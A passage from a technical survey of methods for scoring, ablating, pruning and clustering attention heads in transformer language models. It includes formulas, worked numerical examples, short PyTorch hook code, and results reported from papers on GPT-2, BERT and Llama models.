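Michel, Levy and Neubig, in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), multiply each head's output $o_h$ by a gate $\xi_h$, which equals 1 in the normal model. They take the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the gate and average its absolute value over texts:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|=\mathbb{E}_x\left|o_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}\right|.$$

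The dot product sums over all positions in the text. Taking the absolute value before averaging prevents opposite effects from cancelling. If the derivative is 0.3 on half the texts and −0.3 on the other half, the plain average is zero but the score is 0.3.

One backward pass gives this score for every head, so it takes little enough compute to use on very large models. However, it measures only how fast the loss changes near the gate's normal setting of 1, while ablation moves the gate all the way to 0.

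### Three kinds of ablation and activation patching

Let $M(x)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the log-probability of the right answer, and let $M(x;\,o_h\leftarrow r)$ be its value when $r$ replaces the head's output. The ablation score is

$$\Delta_h=M(x)-M(x;\,o_h\leftarrow r).$$

The replacement output $r$ is zero in zero ablation, the head's average output over a dataset in mean ablation, and the head's output on another text in resample ablation.

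Suppose that only one direction in the residual stream matters, and that $M$ is the sum of what the heads write there. A head writes 6 on the current text, 5 on average and 4 on an unrelated text. Its score is 6 with zero ablation, 1 with mean ablation and 2 with resample ablation. A head that writes nearly the same vector on every text can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. Zero ablation also risks giving later layers an unfamiliar input, as noted earlier.

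Activation patching is a form of resample ablation in which the second text is carefully chosen. For example, "The capital of France is" pairs well with "The capital of Italy is", where $M$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". If $M$ is 5 on the first prompt and −4 on the second, and patching one head from the second prompt into the first lowers $M$ to 3.5, that head accounts for 1.5 of the difference of 9. Patching leaves most of what the two prompts share unchanged, including grammar and the type of answer.

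Researchers can patch in either direction, and the results may differ. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) put values from the second prompt into the first, which they call noising. Denoising does the reverse. Suppose two heads both carry "France" and the model needs only one. Noising either head alone has no effect because the other still supplies it, but denoising either one restores the answer.

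An intervention can also change only part of what a head does or strengthen its attention. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, replace only the keys and values of image tokens with averages from 100 other images, so the head still carries information between words. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) raises a head's attention between two related tokens to 0.99 and measures the change in translation accuracy. This tests whether more attention helps rather than whether the model needs the head.

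### Attribution patching and saturation

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching for all heads at once. It multiplies the change in a head's output by the gradient of $M$:

$$\hat I_h=\bigl(o_h(x')-o_h(x)\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial o_h(x)}.$$

Here $x'$ is the second prompt. Michel and colleagues average the absolute value of $\hat I_h$, with zero as the replacement and the loss as $M$.

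As with gradient scores for tokens, the estimate can fail badly when the output is saturated, or nearly flat. Suppose a head adds 6 to a quantity $z$ and everything else in the model adds −1, so $z = 5$. The probability of the right answer is the logistic function of $z$:

| Measured on | With the head | Without it | True drop | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.724 | 0.040 |
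| Log-probability | −0.007 | −1.313 | 1.307 | 0.040 |
| $z$ itself | 5 | −1 | 6 | 6 |

At $z = 5$, the slope of the probability curve is 0.0066, and multiplying it by 6 gives the estimate of 0.040. The true drop is 18 times as large. Log-probability has the same problem here, so a gradient score based on the usual loss can miss heads that matter for answers to which the model assigns high probability. The logit difference again avoids the problem at the output.

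Attribution patching can still be inaccurate when attention inside the model is saturated. Suppose a patched key lowers a later head's attention score for one token from 8 to −2, relative to its only competitor. The attention weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the gradient estimate of the fall is only 0.003. In tests on Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found many queries and keys with large true effects that attribution patching had ranked low. Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

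They also describe a second source of error, cancellation. If a head's direct effect on the output is 5 and its indirect effect through later layers is −4.5, the true total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero. To reduce this error, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

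Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a second-order term to the estimate. If $\delta$ is the change in the head's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, their corrected estimate is

$$\nabla M\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score, and a value near 1 or above means the estimate may be unreliable. In the probability example, the score is about 3, which correctly flags the estimate. But adding the second term raises the estimated drop only from 0.04 to 0.16, far below the true 0.72, because the curve bends too much for one correction. Splitting the change into three equal steps and correcting each one gives a closer estimate of 0.77.

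Zhang and Wang found that the error comes mainly from how the later network responds to the change. They report that five steps reduced the error by up to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B. Exact checks are still practical for a short list, so Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components with attribution patching and then testing the top ones with activation patching. This identifies heads whose estimated importance was too high, but misses those whose estimates were too low to make the list.

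### What a careful ablation found in GPT-2 small

Even an exact ablation can rank heads wrongly if the code removes the wrong thing. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such an error in existing code and measured its effects in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention block's output, after the output projection had already mixed the heads. Suppose two heads produce 3 and 1, and the projection turns them into 3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (2, −1) = (5, 2). Removing the first head should leave (2, −1). Zeroing the first entry of the output instead leaves (0, 2), which removes part of each head's contribution.

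The correct place to intervene is the projection's input, where each head still has its own slice. For a Llama-style model in the Transformers library, this function zeroes one head:

```python
def zero_head(attn, head, n_heads):
    d = attn.o_proj.in_features // n_heads
    def hook(module, args):
        x = args[0].clone()
        x[..., head * d:(head + 1) * d] = 0
        return (x,)
    return attn.o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
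```

Here `attn` is one layer's attention module and `n_heads` is the number of query heads. Calling `remove()` on the returned handle restores the model. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), a study of 17 models, also calculates the slice from the projection's actual input width, so the method works with grouped-query attention.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. The 144 scores from the wrong method had a correlation of 0.057 with those from the correct one, and the two methods had no heads in common in their top five.

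The choice of metric also mattered. GPT-2 small copied the right word 99.5% of the time but solved none of the problems in a second task, addition, so its accuracy there could not fall. On copying, ablation could cut the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 without changing accuracy, because that word would still rank first. Log-probability avoids both problems because it changes whenever the model's confidence in the right answer changes.

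To avoid choosing and testing heads on the same data, Huang picked the top five from 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on another 100. The comparison used 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five. Specificity is the effect on copying minus the effect on addition. The effects below are average drops in log-probability, in nats (natural-log units), from ablating the heads one at a time:

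| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top five heads, copying | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads, copying | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Heads from the same layers, copying | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity of the top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity of random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

A drop of 0.412 nats multiplies the right word's probability by about 0.66. No control set had an effect that large, and all 144 heads ranked in nearly the same order on the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). This is strong evidence that these heads matter for the copying task in GPT-2 small.

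The evidence that they matter specifically for copying is much weaker. Ablating them also worsened performance on addition by an average of 0.273 nats, about two thirds of the effect on copying. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, specificity fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, so removing them may disrupt many tasks by changing the input to every later layer. The top heads in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 6 layers, did pass the specificity test.

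Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that the unfamiliar input could explain some of the effect. Both models are small and closely related, so the exact numbers may not hold for current decoders. The projection error can occur in any model whose heads share an output projection.

### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later parts of a model compensate for an ablated head, so that the output changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating a whole attention layer caused another layer's contribution to change and make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so could encourage backups.

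*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect for single heads. It starts from a head's direct effect, which is the amount that the head's output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through later layers. With no compensation, replacing the head should lower the logit by about that amount. The repair is therefore

$$\text{self-repair}\approx\text{direct effect}-\text{actual drop in the logit}.$$

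If a head adds 2 directly but the logit falls by only 0.5, the rest of the model has restored 1.5, or 75%.

The study applied resample ablation to several models, including Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens of ordinary training text. To separate repair from noise, it averaged each head's result over the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed incomplete self-repair, meaning that ablating them caused a drop greater than zero but smaller than their full direct effect. A head can therefore have a small ablation score even if it normally contributes a lot to the output.

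Self-repair also makes gradient estimates less reliable, because a direct effect and an opposing indirect effect cause the cancellation error described above. A backup head that starts working only when another head fails is even harder to detect, since a gradient taken at the normal setting may not reflect it.

Kim and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and found that in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. They suggest self-repair as a possible reason, but the contributions could also just be spread across many heads. If 30 heads each supplied 3% of the logit, none would exceed 5% even if nothing compensated for a missing head. Comparing each head's direct effect with its ablation effect would separate the two explanations. Measuring the combined effect of several heads requires ablating them together.

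### How far head rankings agree

The table shows comparisons of head rankings in decoders with up to 13 billion parameters.

| Rankings | Models and tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image and effect under ablation | Ten vision-language models, 1 to 13 billion parameters; naming the main object in a photo | No significant correlation (no coefficient given) |
| Attribution patching and activation patching | Pythia-12B; pairs of matched prompts | Many queries and keys ranked too low; recomputing the softmax fixed most of these errors on one set of prompts |
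| Simple gradients and stronger methods | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B; 12 model–task pairs | No clear disagreement on attention heads, but clear disagreement on MLP blocks |

Kim and colleagues found good evidence against choosing heads by how much they attend to an image. They ablated a random 75% of the heads 10,000 times for each image, then fitted a linear model that predicted the answer's logit from which heads were left intact, and used each head's coefficient as its importance score. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended heavily to the image but had little effect on the answer.

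Their attention score adds up the weights on all image tokens and averages over every word of the prompt, so it may hide a head that is active at only one position. It also counts attention sinks in the image. Attention was more useful for ranking the image tokens. After the researchers weighted each head by its importance, attention correlated at 0.70 with the tokens' measured effects in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The attention weights may be informative because the important heads were identified first.

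The gradient comparison comes from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method trains a ranking of all heads and MLP blocks so that the model still gives the same answer when only the top-ranked components keep their normal values. Its rankings were similar to those from activation patching and from AttnLRP, the relevance method described earlier. Rankings from input times gradient, which here means attribution patching, differed from these mainly in how they ranked MLP blocks.

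That disagreement can be serious. In a separate test, Arora and colleagues measured how well small sets of top-ranked components preserved the right answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. On four subject-verb agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, input times gradient scored 0.42 to 0.50, and integrated gradients, which averages gradients at several points between the two prompts, scored 0.48 to 0.54. On four arithmetic tasks, input times gradient scored 0.02, the same as a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored 0.47 to 0.52. A method that takes little compute can therefore work on one task and fail completely on another in the same model. These figures combine heads and MLP blocks, so they don't show that input times gradient ranked the heads badly.

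Strong methods can also disagree about a particular head. In GPT-2 small, on prompts like the one about Mary and John, activation patching and integrated gradients rank head 6 of layer 9 (both counted from zero) among the lowest, while AttnLRP and the learned rankings place it high. The head may matter mainly when others are missing, which patching one head at a time can't detect.

The type of ablation also affects comparisons. When Arora and colleagues set components to zero instead of replacing them with values from a matched prompt, several gradient methods that had done well became much less accurate. A gradient score that matches activation patching may therefore predict the effects of zero ablation poorly.

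### Checklist for an ablation result

1. Hook position: zero or replace the head's slice of the output projection's input. Check that the other slices don't change and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly.
2. Continuous metric: use log-probability or a logit difference, with accuracy reported alongside it. For gradient estimates, the logit difference is safer when the model is confident.
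3. Held-out data: choose heads on one set of prompts and measure their effects on another. Include prompts with a different wording, because two halves of one template share most of their structure.
4. Layer-matched controls: compare the chosen heads with random sets that have the same number of heads in each layer and leave out the chosen ones. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* used random orderings that matched the number of heads but not their layers, so differences from those controls could partly reflect depth.

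## Selecting sets of heads with gates and pruning

Scoring heads one at a time can miss redundant heads, such as the two that each carried "France" in the earlier patching example. Researchers therefore also look for sets of heads that can perform a task without the rest, either by removing heads in order of importance (pruning) or by learning a gate for each head.

### Why single-head scores don't add up

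The table gives invented losses for two pairs of heads. In the redundant pair, both heads copy the same name to the last position, and the model needs only one copy. In the dependent pair, head B can copy the name only after head A has marked the name's position.

| Heads removed | Loss, redundant pair | Loss, dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 3.0 |
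| A and B | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each redundant head has an ablation score of 0, but removing both raises the loss by 2. Each dependent head has a score of 2, and the two scores add up to 4, although removing both heads raises the loss by only 2. The interaction between the heads measures this mismatch:

$$L_{AB}-L_A-L_B+L_0,$$

where the subscripts show which heads are missing. It is 2 for the redundant pair and −2 for the dependent one.

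Measuring the interaction between every pair of heads in LLaMA-2 7B would take 523,776 joint ablations. These would still miss redundancy among three heads that can all replace one another, because removing any two leaves the third. A complete account requires testing every subset, which Arora and colleagues put at $2^n$ runs for $n$ components, so practical methods search for one good set instead.

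### Greedy removal

In 2019, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by their gradient score, normalised within each layer, and removed 10% of the heads at a time from the bottom of the ranking. The aim is to keep performance high however many heads remain, but the procedure does not involve comparing one set of heads with another.

"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" tested a translation model with 16 heads per layer and a BERT classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Only 8 of the translation model's 96 encoder self-attention heads significantly changed its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, when removed individually, and 4 of those removals raised the score. When heads were removed together, performance held until about 20% of the translation model's heads or 40% of BERT's were gone, then fell sharply. So many heads may look dispensable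 individually but not together because they are redundant, or because many have small effects that don't reach significance on their own.

Recomputing the scores after each removal helps with a redundant pair like A and B, because removing A raises B's ablation score from 0 to 2. But greedy removal can still end with a poor set. Suppose head C can roughly replace A and B combined. The loss is 1.0 with all three heads or with A and B, 1.1 with C and either of the others, 1.2 with C alone, and 2.0 with only A or only B. Greedy removal drops C first because this doesn't raise the loss. Reducing the set to one head then leaves A or B, with a loss of 2.0, although C alone would have given 1.2.

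### Gates with a penalty

Also in 2019, Voita and colleagues let training choose the set. They gave each head a gate $g_h$ and added a penalty on the number of open gates, known as an L0 penalty. A count has no useful gradient, so they made each gate random and penalised its probability of being open:

$$L_{\text{task}}+\beta\sum_h P(g_h\neq 0).$$

The penalty strength β controls how many heads remain. To sample a gate, the method draws a number between 0 and 1, rescales it to a slightly wider range and clips the result to between 0 and 1. If the wider range extends 0.1 past each end, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is clipped to 0, while a draw of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is clipped to 1. Training adjusts the distribution of the draws, and nearly every gate ended up almost always open or almost always closed.

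On English–Russian translation, this method removed 38 of 48 encoder heads with a loss of 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, which are simpler to translate, 4 encoder heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model's score.

However, these numbers describe a retrained encoder. Voita and colleagues continued to train its weights while the gates closed, and some functions moved to the surviving heads. Heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The result shows that an encoder can learn to translate with 10 heads, but the original encoder may have relied on more.

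### Choosing an exact number of heads

The penalty strength is an awkward way to control the size of the set. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021), in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads*, applied Voita and colleagues' method to BERT, raising the strength from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11. Their own method fixes the number at $K$ and learns a weight $w_h$ for each head:

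$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{task}}(g)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_h g_h=K.$$

At each step, the method adds random noise to the weights and opens the gates of the $K$ heads with the highest totals. The noise occasionally lets lower-ranked heads into the set, so the method can test whether they help. The method softens the selection so that gradients can pass through it, then gradually hardens it during training until one set remains.

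With BERT's weights frozen and 24 of its 144 heads left, accuracy stayed above 70% when the heads were chosen by the learned gates, but fell below 50% when they were chosen by the gradient ranking. This is good evidence that the gradient ranking underestimates how many heads the model can do without. When Li and colleagues trained the model and the gates together, 12 heads were enough to limit the drop in accuracy to 5.5%, but here too the remaining heads could learn new functions during training.

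Each new value of $K$ requires a new training run. Arora and colleagues avoid this by drawing $K$ at random at every training step, so a single run produces a ranking that covers all values of $K$. However, each set must then contain all the smaller ones. In the example with heads A, B and C, the best set of two is A and B, but the best single head is C, so no ranking can produce both.

### Causal Head Gating

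Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, use gates to describe what heads do in a large decoder. They freeze the model and fit one gate per head to a set of prompts $x$ and target texts $y$ by minimising

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\rho\sum_h\sigma^{-1}(G_h).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the target text. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the logistic function, clipped to a fixed range, and ρ sets the direction and strength of a small push on every gate. The procedure has three fits:

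1. Fit the gates with ρ = 0, so that only the task matters.
2. Starting from that result, fit them again with a positive ρ, which pushes gates toward 1. The result is $G^+$.
3. Return to the result of step 1 and fit with a negative ρ, which pushes gates toward 0. The result is $G^-$.

A single fit can't separate a head that the task needs from one that makes no difference, since the gates of both may end near 1. The two pushes separate them, because only the gate of the head that makes no difference follows the push both ways. Each role has its own score, shown here for three invented heads:

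| $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitating: $G^-$ | Interfering: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevant: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | **0.95** | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | **0.96** | 0.04 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | **0.94** |

Removing a facilitating head should worsen performance, and removing an interfering head should improve it. The gates act at the same place as the ablation function given earlier, the input of the output projection:

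```python
def add_gates(attn, logits):
    d = attn.o_proj.in_features // len(logits)
    def hook(module, args):
        g = torch.sigmoid(logits).repeat_interleave(d)
        return (args[0] * g.to(args[0].dtype),)
    return attn.o_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(hook)
```

Here `logits` holds one trainable number per query head in the layer. The inverse logistic of a gate is its logit, so the push is ρ times the sum of the clipped logits. Nam and colleagues report that fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

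### Results on Llama 3

Nam and colleagues fitted gates for four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three kinds of task. Averaged over models, these are the percentages of heads that scored at least 0.5:

| Task | Facilitating | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 63.0% |
| Commonsense questions | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 39.0% |

They attribute the higher figure for mathematics to the task's complexity. Its target texts include worked solutions, so the set of heads also has to cover ordinary English and mathematical notation.

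The scores were checked by switching heads on and off in the model gated by $G^+$. Removing facilitating heads lowered the probability of the target text, removing interfering heads raised it, and removing irrelevant heads changed it little. This confirms the roles within the gated model, but many gates there already differ from 1, so a head could behave differently in the normal model.

The roles also vary between runs. The researchers repeated every fit with ten random seeds and counted the heads that were facilitating in all ten and in at least one:

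| Task | Facilitating in | 1B | 3B | 3B Instruct | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | All ten seeds | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| | At least one | 72.1% | 67.9% | 72.8% | 68.5% |
| Commonsense | All ten seeds | 3.9% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| | At least one | 56.6% | 75.4% | 68.2% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | All ten seeds | 38.3% | 24.6% | 18.3% | 25.3% |
| | At least one | 81.1% | 75.1% | 74.4% | 75.0% |

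Redundancy would produce this variation. In the redundant pair above, the push toward 0 closes one gate, and the other stays open because closing it too would raise the loss from 1.0 to 3.0. The random start may determine which gate closes, so head A could be facilitating in one run and irrelevant in the next.

If each of the ten syntax runs picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 94% of heads would be facilitating in at least one run and almost none in all ten. If every run found the same heads, both figures would be 25%. The observed figures, around 70% and 1%, are closer to random choice, but they still imply that some heads are picked much more often than others. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that each suffice for the task. Incomplete fitting could also contribute to the variation between runs, so reporting how well each seed's set performs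 would help.

Interfering heads are even less stable. For any model and task, at most 1.3% of heads were interfering in all ten seeds, but up to 59.2% were interfering in at least one, so a single run is weak evidence that a head does harm.

A contrastive version fits one set of gates to preserve one form of a task and disable another. In Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the researchers fitted gates on five tasks involving words to preserve learning from examples and disable following instructions, then tested them on a sixth task, forming plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse separated the two forms less well. Accuracy with an instruction also fell, to 21%, so some heads probably serve both forms of the task.

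### Shared keys and values

In a model with grouped-query attention, pruning a single query head saves little. Each query head in Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.05 million weights of its own in the query and output projections. Four query heads share the matching key and value weights, which number another 1.05 million. *Correlation-Aware Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore removes a key-value head only after all its query heads have been removed. Until then, the stored keys and values take as much memory as before.

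In *Prune, Update and Trim*, Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme (2026) remove whole groups instead, choosing those whose removal raises perplexity least. This saves more memory but is a poor way to study individual heads, because one important query head can keep three unimportant ones in the set.

*Magnitude Profile Pruning* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing half of all heads cuts total parameters by about 8% with grouped-query attention and by up to 16% without it. Setting the heads' weights to zero made the tested models at most 3.5% faster, because standard software still multiplies by the zeros. To gain more speed, the user has to delete the weights.

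### Pruning results from 2025 and 2026

Dewage and colleagues pruned only attention heads and didn't retrain the models. They compared a gradient ranking with their own, which needs no data and keeps heads with unusually large weights. The table gives perplexity (lower is better) on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Ranking | 12.5% of heads removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
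| Llama 3 8B | Gradient | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Weight size | 20.4 | 41.4 | 7,227 |
| Mistral 7B | Gradient | 93.6 | 13.3 | 54.1 |
| Mistral 7B | Weight size | 22.5 | 121.0 | 1,072 |
| OPT-6.7B | Weight size | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |

Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues measured a perplexity of 6.4 for the unpruned Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of Llama 3 8B. If the two tests are comparable, removing an eighth of the heads already raises the loss by about 0.55 nats per token. The 40% of heads that BERT could lose in 2019 is no guide to how many these models can lose, because BERT had to perform only one classification task, while predicting Wikipedia text draws on many abilities.

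The results come from a single seed. In Mistral 7B, the gradient ranking did far worse with 12.5% of heads removed than with 25%, although the larger set of removed heads includes the smaller one. The extra removals may have undone some of the damage, or that run may have gone wrong.

Pruning heads that mostly attend to a sink seems to do less harm. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so left Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B close to the unpruned models on perplexity and multiple-choice questions. This makes sense if these heads usually add little to the residual stream.

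Removing a single head can also greatly raise or lower accuracy. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) found a first-layer head whose removal cut accuracy on mathematics problems almost to zero. Removing a different head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. That gain is probably an overestimate, because the largest improvement among many heads is partly luck unless it recurs on new problems.

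### Calibration data and missed damage

Most rankings depend on calibration data, the texts used to compute the scores. *NIRVANA* (2025) found that using more calibration examples didn't reliably help and sometimes hurt, while the choice of examples made a difference. In *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution* (2025), changing the calibration data strongly affected pruned models' accuracy on sentiment and science questions, but had little effect on their accuracy in judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both papers cover more than head pruning, but the risk for heads is similar because a head that is idle on every calibration text looks dispensable.

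Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage from pruning. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same questions before and after pruning individual weights. Heavily pruned models often still picked the right answer from a list but failed to produce it in open generation. The answer was usually still available to the model, and one worked example in the prompt often recovered it. In *ShortOPD* (2026), two models pruned of more than just attention heads averaged 51.1 and 69.4 on multiple-choice tests but only 17.2 and 16.2 on generation.

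These evaluations probably also miss damage on long prompts. A head that finds a passage thousands of tokens back is of little use on a short question, so a benchmark of short questions can't detect its loss. Perplexity can hide the damage too, because it averages over all tokens. If pruning raises the loss by 2 nats on one token in a hundred, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats and perplexity by only 2%. None of the results above measures retrieval from long texts, so the size of this effect in pruned decoders is unclear. If a pruned model will be used on long documents, both the calibration and the test data should include them.

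### What a successful pruning shows

If a frozen model still performs a task after pruning, the remaining heads, the MLP blocks and whatever replaced the removed heads are together sufficient for that task. The removed heads may still have computed something useful for it. In the redundant pair, removing B leaves the loss at 1.0 even though B does exactly what A does.

The set may also not be the only sufficient one. *K-MSHC* (2025), which searches for minimal sets of heads, found somewhat different heads in different trials. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative sufficient groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. That study tested neurons, but the same reasoning applies to heads.

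A set of components can be sufficient for a task without being specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared sets of heads and MLP blocks across six tasks and five models. Even unrelated tasks shared most of their components. In Llama 3.2 3B, most of the shared components were MLP blocks, and the few shared heads had general-purpose roles.

Further ablations can settle some of these questions. Removing the selected heads from the full model tests whether it needs them. If performance holds up, other heads can take over, and repeating the search with the selected heads excluded may then find a second sufficient set. Running the selected set on unrelated tasks shows whether it is specific to the original task. Repeating the search with several seeds shows how often each head is selected, which is more informative than any single list.

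## Clustering heads by attention pattern

Importance scores and gates select heads but don't describe them, and the selection can still contain hundreds. Clustering by attention pattern groups heads that attend in similar ways, so a person can inspect a few from each group. Heads in the same group may still have different effects on the output.

The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose texts of several kinds but similar length.
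2. Turn each head's attention patterns into features, or keep the full patterns.
3. Choose a distance between heads.
4. Run a clustering algorithm.
5. Choose the number of clusters, unless the algorithm sets it.
6. Repeat the clustering on other texts and on random subsets of heads.
7. Inspect heads from the middle and the edge of each cluster, on new texts.

### Comparing full patterns

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, compared all 144 heads of BERT-base on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. For each token, they measured how much two heads' attention weights differ, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

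$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(H(P)+H(Q)\bigr),\qquad H(P)=-\sum_j p_j\log_2 p_j.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two rows of weights, and $H$ is entropy, which is high when attention is spread out. The divergence is 0 for identical rows and 1 bit for rows with no token in common. For weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the average row is (0.5, 0.5), so the divergence is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

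This function averages the divergence over positions for every pair of heads:

```python
def head_distances(P):
    H = lambda p: -(p * p.clamp_min(1e-12).log2()).sum(-1)
    D = torch.zeros(len(P), len(P))
    for a in range(len(P)):
        D[a] = (H((P[a] + P) / 2) - (H(P[a]) + H(P)) / 2).mean(-1)
    return D
```

`P` holds the attention patterns of all heads on one text, and the user averages the result over texts. Clark and colleagues' code, *attention analysis*, produces the same kind of matrix. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the heads on a two-dimensional plot whose distances match the matrix as closely as possible. The plot showed several distinct groups, and heads in the same layer were often close together.

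Because both heads read the same text, this comparison needs no rule for matching tokens between texts. But it doesn't account for how far apart tokens are. A head that always attends one token back differs by 1 bit from a head that always attends two tokens back, and by the same amount from one that always attends 100 tokens back.

*Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports divergences of mostly around 0.05 between whole layers, but about 0.2 between heads with the same number in different layers. Matching each head with its most similar counterpart lowered the divergences again.

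### Summary features

Each head can also be described by a short list of numbers. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (Guan, Leng and Li, 2020) uses 21 numbers for each of the 384 heads of BERT-large, averaged over 1,000 passages from SQuAD. Four are the shares of attention on each of the two special tokens, on commas and on full stops. A fifth is the share on the current token. The other 16 divide the remaining attention by distance, in windows that each cover a sixteenth of the text.

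They grouped the heads with k-means, which assigns each head to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its heads, and repeats. With four clusters, they found these types:

| Type | Attention pattern | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Spread widely, including over distant tokens | 26% |
| Diagonal | Mostly on nearby tokens | 27% |
| Dense and vertical | Distant tokens and special tokens | 34% |
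| Vertical | Mostly on special tokens | 13% |

The paper gives the diagonal type's share as 25.56%, but the four shares then add up to only 99%. If the diagonal type had 102 heads, or 26.56%, the total would be 384 heads.

In a decoder, the beginning-of-sequence token and template tokens would replace BERT's special tokens, and the windows would only extend backwards. Distance features can't distinguish a head that attends to verbs from one that attends to repeated names if the verbs and names are equally far back.

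Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured broader properties of the heads in GPT-2 small: average attention distance, entropy, and how much attention changes between texts. They define the last of these, variability, as

$$\frac{\sum_x\sum_{i,j}|\alpha_{ij}(x)-\bar\alpha_{ij}|}{2\sum_x\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}(x)},$$

where $\alpha_{ij}(x)$ is an attention weight on text $x$ and $\bar\alpha_{ij}$ is its average over texts. If a head's weights at some position are (0.9, 0.1) on one text and (0.1, 0.9) on another, its variability there is 0.4. A head that gives the same weights on both texts scores 0. These features are easy to interpret, but heads that attend to quite different tokens can have the same values. Entropy also needs rescaling for length, because even attention has an entropy of 3.3 bits over 10 tokens and 10 bits over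 1,000.

A neural network can learn features by treating each attention pattern as an image and learning to compress and reconstruct it. The compressed version serves as the pattern's feature vector. These features can capture shapes that nobody thought to define, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning.

### How attention sinks distort distances

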